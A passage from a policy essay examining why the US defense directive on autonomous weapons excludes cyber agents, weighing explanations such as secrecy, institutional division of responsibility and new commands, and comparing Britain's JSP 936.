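
### Why the rules differ

Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the exclusion. If officials thought cyber agents were harder to assure, they would have reason to demand more evidence, not to leave them out of a directive about testing. The directive's limit on geographic area may not suit software attacks, which have no clear area, but that limit dates only from 2023 and so cannot explain an exclusion made in 2012. The rest of the directive, on human judgement, opponents who adapt and retesting after changes, would make sense for a cyber agent with little rewriting.

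Secrecy probably explains why outsiders know so little about how the military tests cyber agents, but not why those agents need a separate policy. The Pentagon can publish a rule and keep the results of each review secret, as it can for a classified missile. The 2026 memorandum is public but calls for a classified annex and lets agencies set test methods at whatever level of classification is appropriate.

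The exclusion lasted because the directive grew out of concern about weapons that apply force without a person choosing the target, and the international debate still focuses on such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of countries and campaign groups want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds. A program that isolates servers does not fit easily into that debate. The Pentagon kept the exclusion when it renewed the directive in 2023 with only minor changes.

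The division of responsibility between institutions is the best-supported explanation, because it matches the reason Horowitz gave. The 2026 memorandum divides the work again. It requires the defense secretary to update the weapons directive, while the White House budget office and a separate committee on national security systems write the policy for AI in those systems. Both groups had 90 days, and the memorandum does not require them to agree on what counts as enough evidence for a system that falls between the two policies.

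Newer organisations may deepen the split. The United States already has a Cyber Command, and in September 2026 the defense secretary announced another command to bring together military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). In early December its leaders were still working to meet deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). One command for all drones could help the services share test data and accident reports, but it could also leave swarm experts and cyber-agent experts in different organisations.

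Britain's defence ministry draws the boundary differently. Its policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI in both physical machines and software, which shows that the two kinds of system can share rules even though their technical problems differ. Evidence is still not equally easy to collect for both, as the British cyber defence trials showed when an agent moved from its simulator to a more realistic network.

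The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that cyber agents are harder to assure, but it may still cause practical problems for systems in both categories. For example, an armed drone might also be able to break into the wireless network of a building it flies over. The weapons directive would require tests of the drone and its explosives, while other policies would govern the hacking tool. Each team could complete its tests without checking whether the tool might spread through the drone's radio to the rest of the swarm.
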